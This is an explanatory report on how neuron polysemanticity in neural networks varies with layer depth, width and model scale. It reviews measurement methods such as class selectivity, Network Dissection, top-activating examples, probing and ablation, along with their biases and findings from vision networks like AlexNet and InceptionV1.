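# How neuron polysemanticity varies with layer depth, network width and model scale

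## Polysemantic neurons, and the difference between depth, width and scale

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several kinds of input with no apparent connection between them. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one kind. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discusses the best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Language models contain such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small one-layer model with a neuron that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue.

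Polysemantic neurons make it harder to explain a network through its parts. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately. How serious this is depends on how common such neurons are and where they sit. It therefore matters whether neurons are more polysemantic in early, middle or late layers, whether they are less polysemantic in networks with more neurons, and whether either pattern holds in the largest models, which people most want to inspect.

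By 2023 much of the field had given up on understanding language models by studying single neurons. But in October 2026, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. He based the estimate on preliminary audits.

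### Neurons in image models and in language models

In a convolutional network, the older type of image model, a neuron is a channel. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons over a small patch of the image, such as five by five positions, and passes the result through a nonlinearity, usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The same weights slide over the whole image, so the channel produces a map with one activation for each position. Researchers commonly reduce this map to its maximum or average to study what the channel responds to.

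A transformer, the design behind current language models, has its neurons in its MLP blocks. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An MLP block expands this vector *x* into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinearity *f* to each, and projects the result back:

output = W_out · f(W_in · x)

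Each entry in the output of *f* is a neuron. One row of W_in determines what the neuron responds to, and the neuron adds one column of W_out, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In GPT-2 and many models of its generation, *f* is GELU, a smoothed ReLU whose output never falls below about −0.17. Such a neuron is more or less either on or off, and researchers can start working out what it does from the texts that produce its highest activations.

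Most current language models use a gated neuron instead. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, name OLMo and Llama as users of the variant called SwiGLU, and Gemma as a user of its near twin GEGLU. A gated neuron has two input vectors. One produces a gate value, g = w_gate · x, and the other a linear value, u = w_in · x. The activation is their product, after a nonlinearity on the gate only:

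a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

Swish resembles ReLU in that it is close to *g* when *g* is large and close to zero when *g* is very negative, but it has a shallow dip to about −0.28 in between. However, *u* can have any sign and size, so the activation can too. With *g* = 3 and *u* = −4, the activation is about −11.4, so the neuron fires strongly but subtracts its output vector. With *g* = −1 and *u* = −4, Swish(*g*) and *u* are both negative, so the activation is weakly positive, about 1.1.

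A neuron's positive and negative activations, its poles, may have quite different functions. Gerstner and Schütze built a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by all four combinations of gate sign and linear sign, and ran it on OLMo-7B. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector that points toward the word "again". In 67.7 percent of cases its gate was positive and its linear value negative, and the strongest of these activations came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The activations related to "again" itself occurred when both values were negative, which was the case 17 percent of the time. A list of the neuron's highest and lowest activations would have missed them. Anyone counting polysemantic neurons in a gated model therefore has to choose whether to count neurons or poles, a choice that hardly arises in GPT-2.

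### Why the neuron basis is special

A layer's activations form a vector that can be described in any set of coordinates, but the nonlinearity sets the neuron coordinates apart. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its coordinates special. ReLU does this because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU outputs (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes what the network computes, so the coordinates of an MLP layer are not interchangeable with any others.

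The residual stream has no privileged basis. Leaving normalization aside, it is involved only in matrix multiplications and additions, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get identical outputs. Because its coordinates are arbitrary, it makes little sense to ask whether the 412th one is polysemantic, though one can ask this about the 412th neuron in an MLP block. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but, as Elhage and colleagues noted, does not guarantee that they will.

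### Features, and what counts as one

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "text in German" or "a curve at this angle". Olah and colleagues treated features as directions in a layer's activation space. The network may represent a feature with a single neuron or spread it over many. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several that look unrelated.

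Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which inputs "look unrelated". InceptionV1 has a dog-head neuron that responds to heads facing left and to heads facing right. The two sets of pictures differ a good deal, but Olah and colleagues treat them as cases of one thing, which is surely correct. A harder case is a gated neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. It is active on two unrelated prompts, one about a program for cracking passwords, John the Ripper, and one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The neuron mixes two topics if judged by its inputs, but it has a single function if judged by its output, because its negative pole promotes the token "John" on both prompts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that a neuron's label can depend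 on what the investigator counts as a single concept, and they prefer to classify neurons by the computations they take part in.

Large surveys cover too many neurons for researchers to debate how to interpret each one. Many of them record only how strongly a unit responds to each of a set of labelled categories. A unit that responds to several variables or categories shows mixed selectivity, a term from neuroscience that is more neutral than polysemanticity. For example, a unit that fires for huskies and for malamutes shows mixed selectivity over breeds, whether or not "sled dog" counts as a single feature. The term describes measured behaviour without implying anything about its cause.

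### An observation and a hypothesis about its cause

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, while superposition is a hypothesis about why it happens. Under this hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, and the resulting interference is tolerable because few features are present at once. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters a great deal for the question of width. Adding neurons should reduce polysemanticity if a shortage of neurons causes it, but may have no effect if the cause is something else.

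Polysemanticity can also have other causes. Suppose a layer has two gated neurons and represents only two features, which lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are orthogonal and there are as many neurons as features, yet each neuron responds to both features. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case, along with features that a network encodes nonlinearly and compositional representations that contain no features.

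Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a polysemantic neuron achieves a lower training loss than a monosemantic one, even without superposition. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty, but otherwise three tokens are equally likely, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers arrived at this example after they tried to eliminate polysemanticity by forcing activations to be sparse, down to one active neuron at a time, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

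So the observation does not establish the hypothesis, and for some time there was little direct evidence for it. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that interpretability researchers often treated superposition as the default mainly because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, which introduced the term to this discussion, now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and blames faults in the architecture and weak tools.

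The hypothesis led researchers to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a set of rarely active features, usually many more than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Many later studies analyze such features instead of neurons.

### Keeping depth, width and scale apart

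Depth is a layer's position between input and output. Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Scale is the size of the whole model, usually measured by its number of parameters. The three are easy to confuse because bigger models tend to have both more layers and wider ones.

GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. According to the study notes *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*, the smallest model has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, while the largest, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. An MLP block in the small model has 3,072 neurons, four times the length of the residual stream, according to Modular's tutorial *Step 01*. At the same ratio, XL has 6,400 neurons per layer and 307,200 in total, which matches the figure in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The parameter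 counts below come from OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 4.0 |
| Length of the residual stream | 768 | 1,600 | 2.1 |
| Neurons per layer | 3,072 | 6,400 | 2.1 |
| Neurons in total | 36,864 | 307,200 | 8.3 |
| Parameters | 124 million | 1,558 million | 12.6 |

Parameters grow faster than neurons because each neuron in XL has more weights. A neuron in the small model has 768 weights for reading from the residual stream and 768 for writing to it, while one in XL has 1,600 of each. If XL's neurons turned out to be less polysemantic than the small model's, we could not tell from this comparison alone whether the reason was that each layer has twice as many neurons, that the model has four times as many layers, or that each neuron has a larger input.

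To compare layers across models of different sizes, one must match them either by number or by relative depth. The tenth layer is nearly the last in GPT-2 small but falls within the first quarter of GPT-2 XL. If results are averaged over all layers, an effect of depth can look like an effect of scale. When OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score explanations of neurons in smaller language models, the method worked poorly on larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". If that guess is right, part of the apparent effect of scale is due to depth.

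The effect of scale also depends on whether a study reports the share of neurons or their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These figures measure sparsity, not polysemanticity, but a large model can likewise have a smaller proportion of polysemantic neurons than a small one and still have many more of them.

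The two GPT-2 models were at least trained on the same text, the web pages that Radford, Wu and colleagues called WebText. Models from different families usually differ in training data as well as architecture. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but only one and a half times as many neurons. Its 458,752 neurons are arranged in fewer, wider layers and are gated, unlike GPT-2's, and Meta trained it on different and far more text. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLP blocks, width is ambiguous because a layer contains many more neurons than any one token uses. To isolate width cleanly, researchers can train the same network on the same data several times, changing only the number of neurons per layer, but this is cheap only for small networks and very expensive for large ones.

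## How mixed selectivity is measured, and how a measure can create a trend

Researchers have no agreed test for a polysemantic neuron. They use at least seven measures, most of which capture something narrower, such as how strongly a unit prefers one class or how well a person can guess what activates it. If a measure's error grows with depth or size, it will look like a trend in the network, while an error that is the same for every neuron barely affects comparisons between layers or models.

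### The class selectivity index

Surveys of image classifiers often use an index adapted from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, averaged each channel's activation over all positions in an image, then over all test images of a class, and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean response to its best class and μ_rest is its mean response to all the others. A unit with a mean response of 6 to its best class and 2 to the rest scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The score is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if activations are never negative, as after a ReLU. For a gated neuron with means of 1 and −0.5, the formula gives 3.

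The index is a poor guide to polysemanticity. Suppose a unit responds with 6 to two unrelated classes and with 0 to everything else. If the dataset has ten classes, μ_rest is 0.67 and the unit scores 0.8. If it has 1,000, as ImageNet does, μ_rest is 0.006 and the unit scores 0.998, nearly the maximum, although it is just as mixed. Morcos and colleagues also pointed out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which counts information about several classes. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as they did when the researchers added batch normalization.

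Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on about 5,200 units of the image classifier AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, and concluded that the index gives "misleadingly high estimates". Even the most selective units failed to respond to many images of their own class, responded to many images of other classes, or both. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses the name "class selectivity index" for a different score, based on the labels of the images that activate a neuron most.

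Morcos and colleagues found that their index rises with depth, but we should expect some rise from the task alone. The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and training pushes the layers before it to separate the classes. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) reports high class selectivity in the fully connected layer just before the classifier. An early curve detector may be perfectly monosemantic and still score near 0, because curves occur in pictures of every class. Morcos and colleagues cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A rising index is therefore weak evidence that later layers have fewer polysemantic neurons.

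### Overlap with labelled image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested units against a much longer list of concepts, including colors, textures, objects and their parts. Their dataset, Broden, marks most of these pixel by pixel. For each channel, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset. They enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the image, kept the region above that level, and compared it with the region labelled for each concept:

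IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept if their intersection over union (IoU), the area of overlap divided by the combined area, was above 0.04, with both areas totalled over many images. This cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 share only about 8 percent of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that overlap does not show whether the network uses the channel for that concept. Bau and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism by showing that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

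A bigger problem for studying mixed selectivity is that Bau and colleagues kept only the best label when a channel passed the threshold for several concepts. A channel that detects both dogs and cars therefore counts as one detector, just like one that detects only dogs. A low score is also ambiguous. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, acknowledges that a channel may detect something missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room, or something finer than its labels, such as the leg of a wooden stool.

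A fixed list of concepts also favors layers whose features are on it. Broden has 584 objects and 234 parts, but only 47 textures and 11 colors. Bau and colleagues scored a layer by the number of different concepts it detects, so a layer could gain at most 11 points from color detectors, however many good ones it had. They also asked crowd workers whether the Broden labels fitted the image patches that most activated AlexNet's units. Among units that people could interpret, the workers accepted 37 percent of these labels in the first convolutional layer and 71 percent in the fifth. They accepted 82 and 91 percent of the labels written by people, so most of the gap between the layers probably comes from the list rather than the neurons.

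The activation threshold has a similar effect. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) lowered the threshold for 100 randomly chosen units and found more color labels and fewer object labels. Since color detectors are most common in early layers and object detectors in late ones, the choice of threshold alone could make a depth trend steeper or flatter.

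### Top-activating examples

A simpler method is to show people the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the inputs have something in common. Elhage and colleagues did this in blinded experiments on language models, and recorded whether a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis. They seem to have used only three raters, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*.

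A neuron's top-activating examples can give a very incomplete picture of what it responds to. Suppose a neuron fires with activation 10 on topic A, which appears in 1 percent of inputs, and with activation 1 on an unrelated topic B, which appears in another 5 percent. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, the top 20 examples are all about A, so a rater would call the neuron monosemantic, even though B accounts for five sixths of its firings. If we weight firings by their strength, A accounts for two thirds of the total activation.

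The result also depends on how researchers exclude weak activations. If they keep only activations above half the maximum, B disappears, but if they keep the top 5 percent of inputs, they get four examples of B for every example of A. Cammarata acknowledges that his estimate of 90 percent depends on such choices. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Whether this makes it mixed depends on the threshold and on what counts as one thing.

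Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a real case much like A and B. A channel in the last stage of the image classifier ResNet-50 has high activations for snow and skiing and lower ones for dog-like animals. To find out how much the lower activations matter, they set each channel to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every image in ImageNet's validation set. The 100 images with the highest activations, 0.2 percent of the set, accounted for 0.3 percent of a channel's total effect in the first layer and 2.0 percent in the last stage. For the top tenth of images, the figures were 12 and 39 percent. Top examples thus leave out more of what early channels do, so early channels may look less polysemantic than they are. Language models may differ. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in one language model have most of their influence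 when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 percent.

Raters can also miss abstract concepts, which would make late layers look more polysemantic than they are. In language models, many late neurons relate more to the next word than to the text so far. Cammarata describes a tool that attributed unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In image models, the bias may go the other way. The crowd workers in the AlexNet study agreed most often about the fifth layer, and Bau and colleagues suggest that people recognize objects and parts more easily than the shapes and textures in lower layers.

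### Forced-choice tests

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could predict what a unit does. Each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two further images activates it more. Guessing gives a score of 50 percent. The study tested 767 units from nine models, and 30 people judged each unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, also used human tests to compare neurons with learned dictionaries of features.

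A unit can be predictable and still polysemantic. If the nine strongly activating images show cat faces and car fronts, a participant can tell that a new cat face will activate the unit more than an empty beach will. Participants may also do better on late layers simply because they can name the objects there.

The score depends heavily on the choice of test images. The standard version uses the most and least activating images in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the test images from the 99th percentile of activations instead, accuracy dropped sharply. One possible reason is that some units behave like the neuron that responds to A and B. A fills the top 1 percent of that neuron's inputs, so all the strong examples show A, while an image at the 95th percentile shows B. The researchers considered this objection and replied that their units' activations tapered off smoothly, with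 no separate peaks. This makes such units a less likely explanation for the drop, but the content of the images can change even when activations taper off smoothly.

### Explanations and simulated activations

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that using people to test all of the roughly 7,000 units in the image model GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. OpenAI automated this kind of testing for language models in 2023. According to Oikarinen and Weng, GPT-4 received the five text excerpts that activated a neuron most, wrote an explanation of the neuron, and then used that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on five to ten new excerpts. The usual score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

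An explanation can correlate highly with a neuron's activations and still miss most of what the neuron responds to. For the neuron with activations of 10 on A and 1 on B, the explanation "fires on A" has a correlation of 0.98 with the real activations, though it leaves out five sixths of the firings. If the activation on B were 5, the correlation would fall to 0.66.

Oikarinen and Weng propose several changes. They use different models to write and to test an explanation, because a single model might misunderstand a concept the same way both times, and the explanation would still score well. They also allow an explanation to be a weighted sum of concepts, such as "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled", which suits neurons with more than one role. In addition to correlation, they measure how the network's performance changes when simulated activations replace a neuron's real ones. This score puts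 more weight on the activations that the network depends on.

All these scores depend on the explainer's skill as well as on how clear the neuron's function is. If neurons in large models or late layers have subtler functions, a weak explainer will give them low scores even if each has only one function. Comparisons over time have the same problem. Cammarata recalls that OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, far below his own estimate for a newer model in 2026. The models, the tools and the definition of success all changed, so nobody can attribute the difference to the networks alone.

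### Sparse probing

In sparse probing, researchers choose a feature and look for neurons that represent it. They label each input by whether it contains, for example, German text, and train a linear classifier to predict the label from only *k* neurons in a layer. If a classifier using one neuron is nearly as accurate as one using the whole layer, that neuron distinguishes German from everything else in the dataset.

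A neuron that a probe finds accurate for one feature may still respond to others. A probe for topic A could set its threshold at an activation of 5 and make no mistakes, even though the neuron fires mostly on B, if B's activations stay below 5. Probing also selects the best neurons in a layer, and a wider layer has more candidates, so the best neuron for German may be more accurate in a large model even if the typical neuron is just as mixed as in a small one. As with Broden, the results also depend on which features researchers choose to label. A list of grammatical categories will favor different layers from a list of famous people.

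### Ablation

Ablation measures how much a neuron contributes by fixing its activation at zero or at its mean and checking how much worse the network performs. The choice of value affects the result. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their mean reduced performance significantly more than setting them to zero.

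The size of the damage does not show how many functions a neuron has. Learning that requires examining what the neuron does in different contexts, as Shone and Dunlap did with the neuron that promotes "John".

Small and large models are also hard to compare because, as Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the same change in output can mean far more internal damage in a large model. Destroying 95 percent of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a lot, but GPT-4 might still predict most common tokens roughly right with only 5 percent of its circuits left. inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, but part of that trend may reflect how much damage a large model can take before its average loss rises noticeably. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because larger models usually have a lower loss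 to begin with, so a 2.9 percent rise is smaller in absolute terms and the test is stricter.

### Which units enter the average

Units that never fire can change a layer's average selectivity even if the active units stay the same. Morcos and colleagues gave these dead units a class selectivity index of 0. If 80 of a layer's 100 units score 0.5 and the other 20 are dead, the average is 0.4 with the dead units and 0.5 without them. If a larger share of units is dead in wider networks, counting them will make selectivity seem to fall with width.

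Mixture-of-experts models make the choice harder, as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* shows. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 percent) in the experts chosen for each token, but they did not trim the shared expert, which processes every token. By inneratom-ai's calculation, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons when the shared expert is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent. The choice of tokens also matters. Neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the model sends to them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting of tokens. The check did not cover the model that Tigges and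 colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

A network's average selectivity also depends on how its layers are weighted. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) averages the units in each layer first and then averages the layers. If one layer has 64 units with an average selectivity of 0.2 and another has 512 units with an average of 0.6, this method gives 0.40. A plain average over all units gives 0.56, because most units are in the more selective layer. Raw counts of selective units can also rise simply because a network has more units. Morcos and colleagues suggested that this might partly explain why Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors in some networks.

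A unit's measured selectivity also depends on where the unit is read. In ResNets, each block computes a change F(x) and adds it to its input x, much as an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Suppose that in one channel F(x) is 1 for dogs and 0 for snow, while x is 0 for dogs and 5 for snow. The channel is a dog detector before the addition but responds mostly to snow afterward, because of what earlier blocks wrote there. These are two different units, and a study that reads channels after the addition will partly measure the selectivity of earlier layers. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled convolution layers, normalization layers and the outputs of such blocks.

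### The interpretability illusion and the choice of dataset

Any of these measures can give a different answer on different data. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers collected the sentences from several datasets that most activated what they called neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Those from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone using only one of these datasets would have had a convincing but wrong explanation.

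Bolukbasi and colleagues then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons on four datasets totaling about 625,000 sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether a list contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the lists of top examples and 14 percent of the random lists. The patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

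The researchers attributed the result to annotator error and two properties of the data and the model. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction lie in a different part of the space for each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to have similar meanings, so the top ten in any direction usually have something in common. Word frequencies gave further evidence. In 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. When the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets were combined, this happened in only 7.4 percent of pairs.

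The result applies less directly to MLP neurons than later citations might suggest. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence. These coordinates belong to what this report calls the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that random directions produced patterns just as often as the coordinates did. By contrast, when Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent. The BERT study is strong evidence against trusting top examples from a single dataset, but it does not show that MLP neurons lack stable meanings.

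Later researchers have tried to guard against the illusion by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that predict a particular next token, using prompts from the Pile, a large collection of different kinds of text. Each neuron's top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's subsets. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

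In November 2026, testingthewaters (2026) raised the same objection to Cammarata's essay and its companion paper by Tigges and colleagues. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* argued that the prompts and documents behind such results are "of paramount importance", because interpretability is meant to anticipate unexpected behavior in new situations. Besides asking what data the researchers used, testingthewaters proposed harder tests, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, random strings of words, rare tokens that cause strange behavior, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

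The post reports no experiments, so it does not show that neurons would look more mixed on such inputs. But the concern is reasonable, and it also applies to comparisons between models. A neuron that responds to German, chemistry and computer code will look monosemantic if the test data contain only chemistry. If large models have more neurons with roles in specialized kinds of text, a narrow dataset will miss more of those roles in large models than in small ones. Large models would then appear to have a smaller share of polysemantic neurons, even if the true share were the same.

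## Surveys of vision networks: selectivity by layer and by model

In layer-by-layer surveys of many image classifiers, researchers have consistently found that neurons near the input mostly respond to colors, edges and textures, while neurons near the output respond more often to object parts and whole objects. Their results differ on whether late neurons are also more polysemantic. In AlexNet, people could describe a larger share of the neurons in the last convolutional layer than in the first, but in InceptionV1 they could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer.

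### From color detectors to object detectors

Bau and colleagues compared all five convolutional layers in two versions of AlexNet, one trained to recognize objects in ImageNet and the other to recognize scenes, such as kitchens and coasts, in Places205. In both versions, color and texture detectors dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. The scene network had more detectors for high-level concepts, perhaps because recognizing the objects in a scene helps to identify it.

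Some of this shift follows from the architecture. A channel in AlexNet's first layer takes input from a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which is too small to contain a recognizable object. Each later layer combines patches from the layer before, so its channels cover more of the image. The training task also matters. Bau and colleagues examined networks trained on unlabelled images, for example by putting shuffled pieces of a picture back in order. Even the last convolutional layers of these networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to color gray photographs had almost no color detectors, since its input contained no color. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever concepts the task requires.

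Bau and colleagues also measured how many of a layer's neurons make sense to people, which counts of detectors do not show. They took descriptions that people had written for the scene network's units in an earlier study, showed crowd workers the 15 image patches that activated each unit most, and asked whether the description fitted most of the patches. The table gives the number of units for which the workers agreed with the description, and how often workers accepted the automatic Broden label for those units.

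| Convolutional layer | Units | Units with an agreed description | Share | Broden labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 49% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 76% | 71% |

The share of units that raters could describe dips in the second layer and then rises to about three quarters. This is the best evidence from human raters that late layers of an image network can be more readable than early ones, but the test was lenient. A description only had to fit most of the patches, so a unit with nine patches of lamps and six of windows would pass as a lamp detector. The raters also saw only the patches that activated each unit most strongly.

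A label may fit a unit's images but describe the wrong level of feature. Bau and colleagues show a fourth-layer unit that people described as detecting windows, which are objects, and the automatic method labelled "chequered", which is a texture. Both descriptions fit the images. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lists similar cases in an early layer. Many units there look like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes, but their best automatic label was a weak match with some object. One unit that seems to detect left-pointing whiskers was best matched with "cat". Such errors add spurious object detectors to early layers, so the real shift from simple to complex features is probably steeper than it appears in automatic counts.

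### Why late neurons can be more class-selective and less readable

Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity rises with depth, but this does not settle whether neurons in late layers are easier to interpret. Their index is a poor guide to interpretability because a clear curve detector scores near 0 and a neuron that mixes two unrelated classes scores near 1.

A classifier can still separate classes using such mixed neurons. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 for cats and cars, and another has an activation of 1 for cats and boats. If the final layer adds the two, the sum is 2 for a cat and 1 for a car or a boat, so the network can identify cats even though neither neuron does so alone. The late layers can separate the classes with one neuron per class or with overlapping groups of neurons, and the index will be high in both cases.

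Rising class selectivity shows that late neurons carry more information about the image's class. Only a test of readability can show whether each neuron follows a rule that a person could state. Rising selectivity is therefore compatible with the results for both AlexNet, where more of the late neurons were readable, and InceptionV1, where hardly any were.

### InceptionV1 from its first layers to its last

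InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network from 2014. It begins with three ordinary convolutional layers, followed by nine blocks named mixed3a to mixed5b. Each block runs filters of different sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs. Researchers including Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata spent years describing its neurons and the connections between them.

Olah and colleagues had the most success interpreting neurons near the input. They sorted the units in the first five layers into families of detectors for curves, boundaries and similar features. They could also follow how the network builds complex detectors from simple ones. For example, it combines curves into a circle detector, and eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog-head detector. They also found that they could understand some neurons that had at first seemed inscrutable.

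In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then studied one family of neurons in detail. They chose curve detectors because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track properties of images that people can put into words, and this family seemed a good place to test that. They concluded that these neurons do detect curves and together cover every orientation. They wrote that the whole network could in principle be reverse engineered if every neuron were like this, but they already knew that some were not.

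The last layer was the hardest to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when the group first studied it, almost none of its neurons were easily interpretable. 高 (2026) puts the usual estimate at about 5 percent in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. In AlexNet, crowd workers agreed on descriptions for 76 percent of units in the last convolutional layer.

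The two figures are not directly comparable. The InceptionV1 figure reflects the judgement of researchers who were trying to explain each neuron fully, and they would not have accepted a description that fitted most of 15 patches. The networks also differ. Cammarata blames both InceptionV1's architecture and the old tools for the decline in readability from early to late layers, and finds almost all of the last layer readable in a repaired version. If the architecture is the cause, we should not expect the same decline in networks with other designs.

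### Gaps among the early neurons

The early layers may also be less tidy than they first appeared. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. To avoid judging a feature only by its strongest activations, Gorton divided its activation range, from zero to the maximum, into ten equal intervals and looked at random images from each.

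Gorton compared autoencoder features with the curve detectors, probably the best understood neurons in the network, by presenting artificial curves at many orientations to both. Some features closely matched known curve neurons, while others responded to curves at orientations for which there was no neuron. The layer represents curves at those orientations through combinations of neurons, so examining neurons one at a time would have missed them.

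Other features came from neurons that researchers had struggled to classify. The guided tour could not assign neuron 44, in the second layer, to any family. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness changes in several directions, color contrasts, and more complex striped patterns. It also split a neuron in mixed3b that responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

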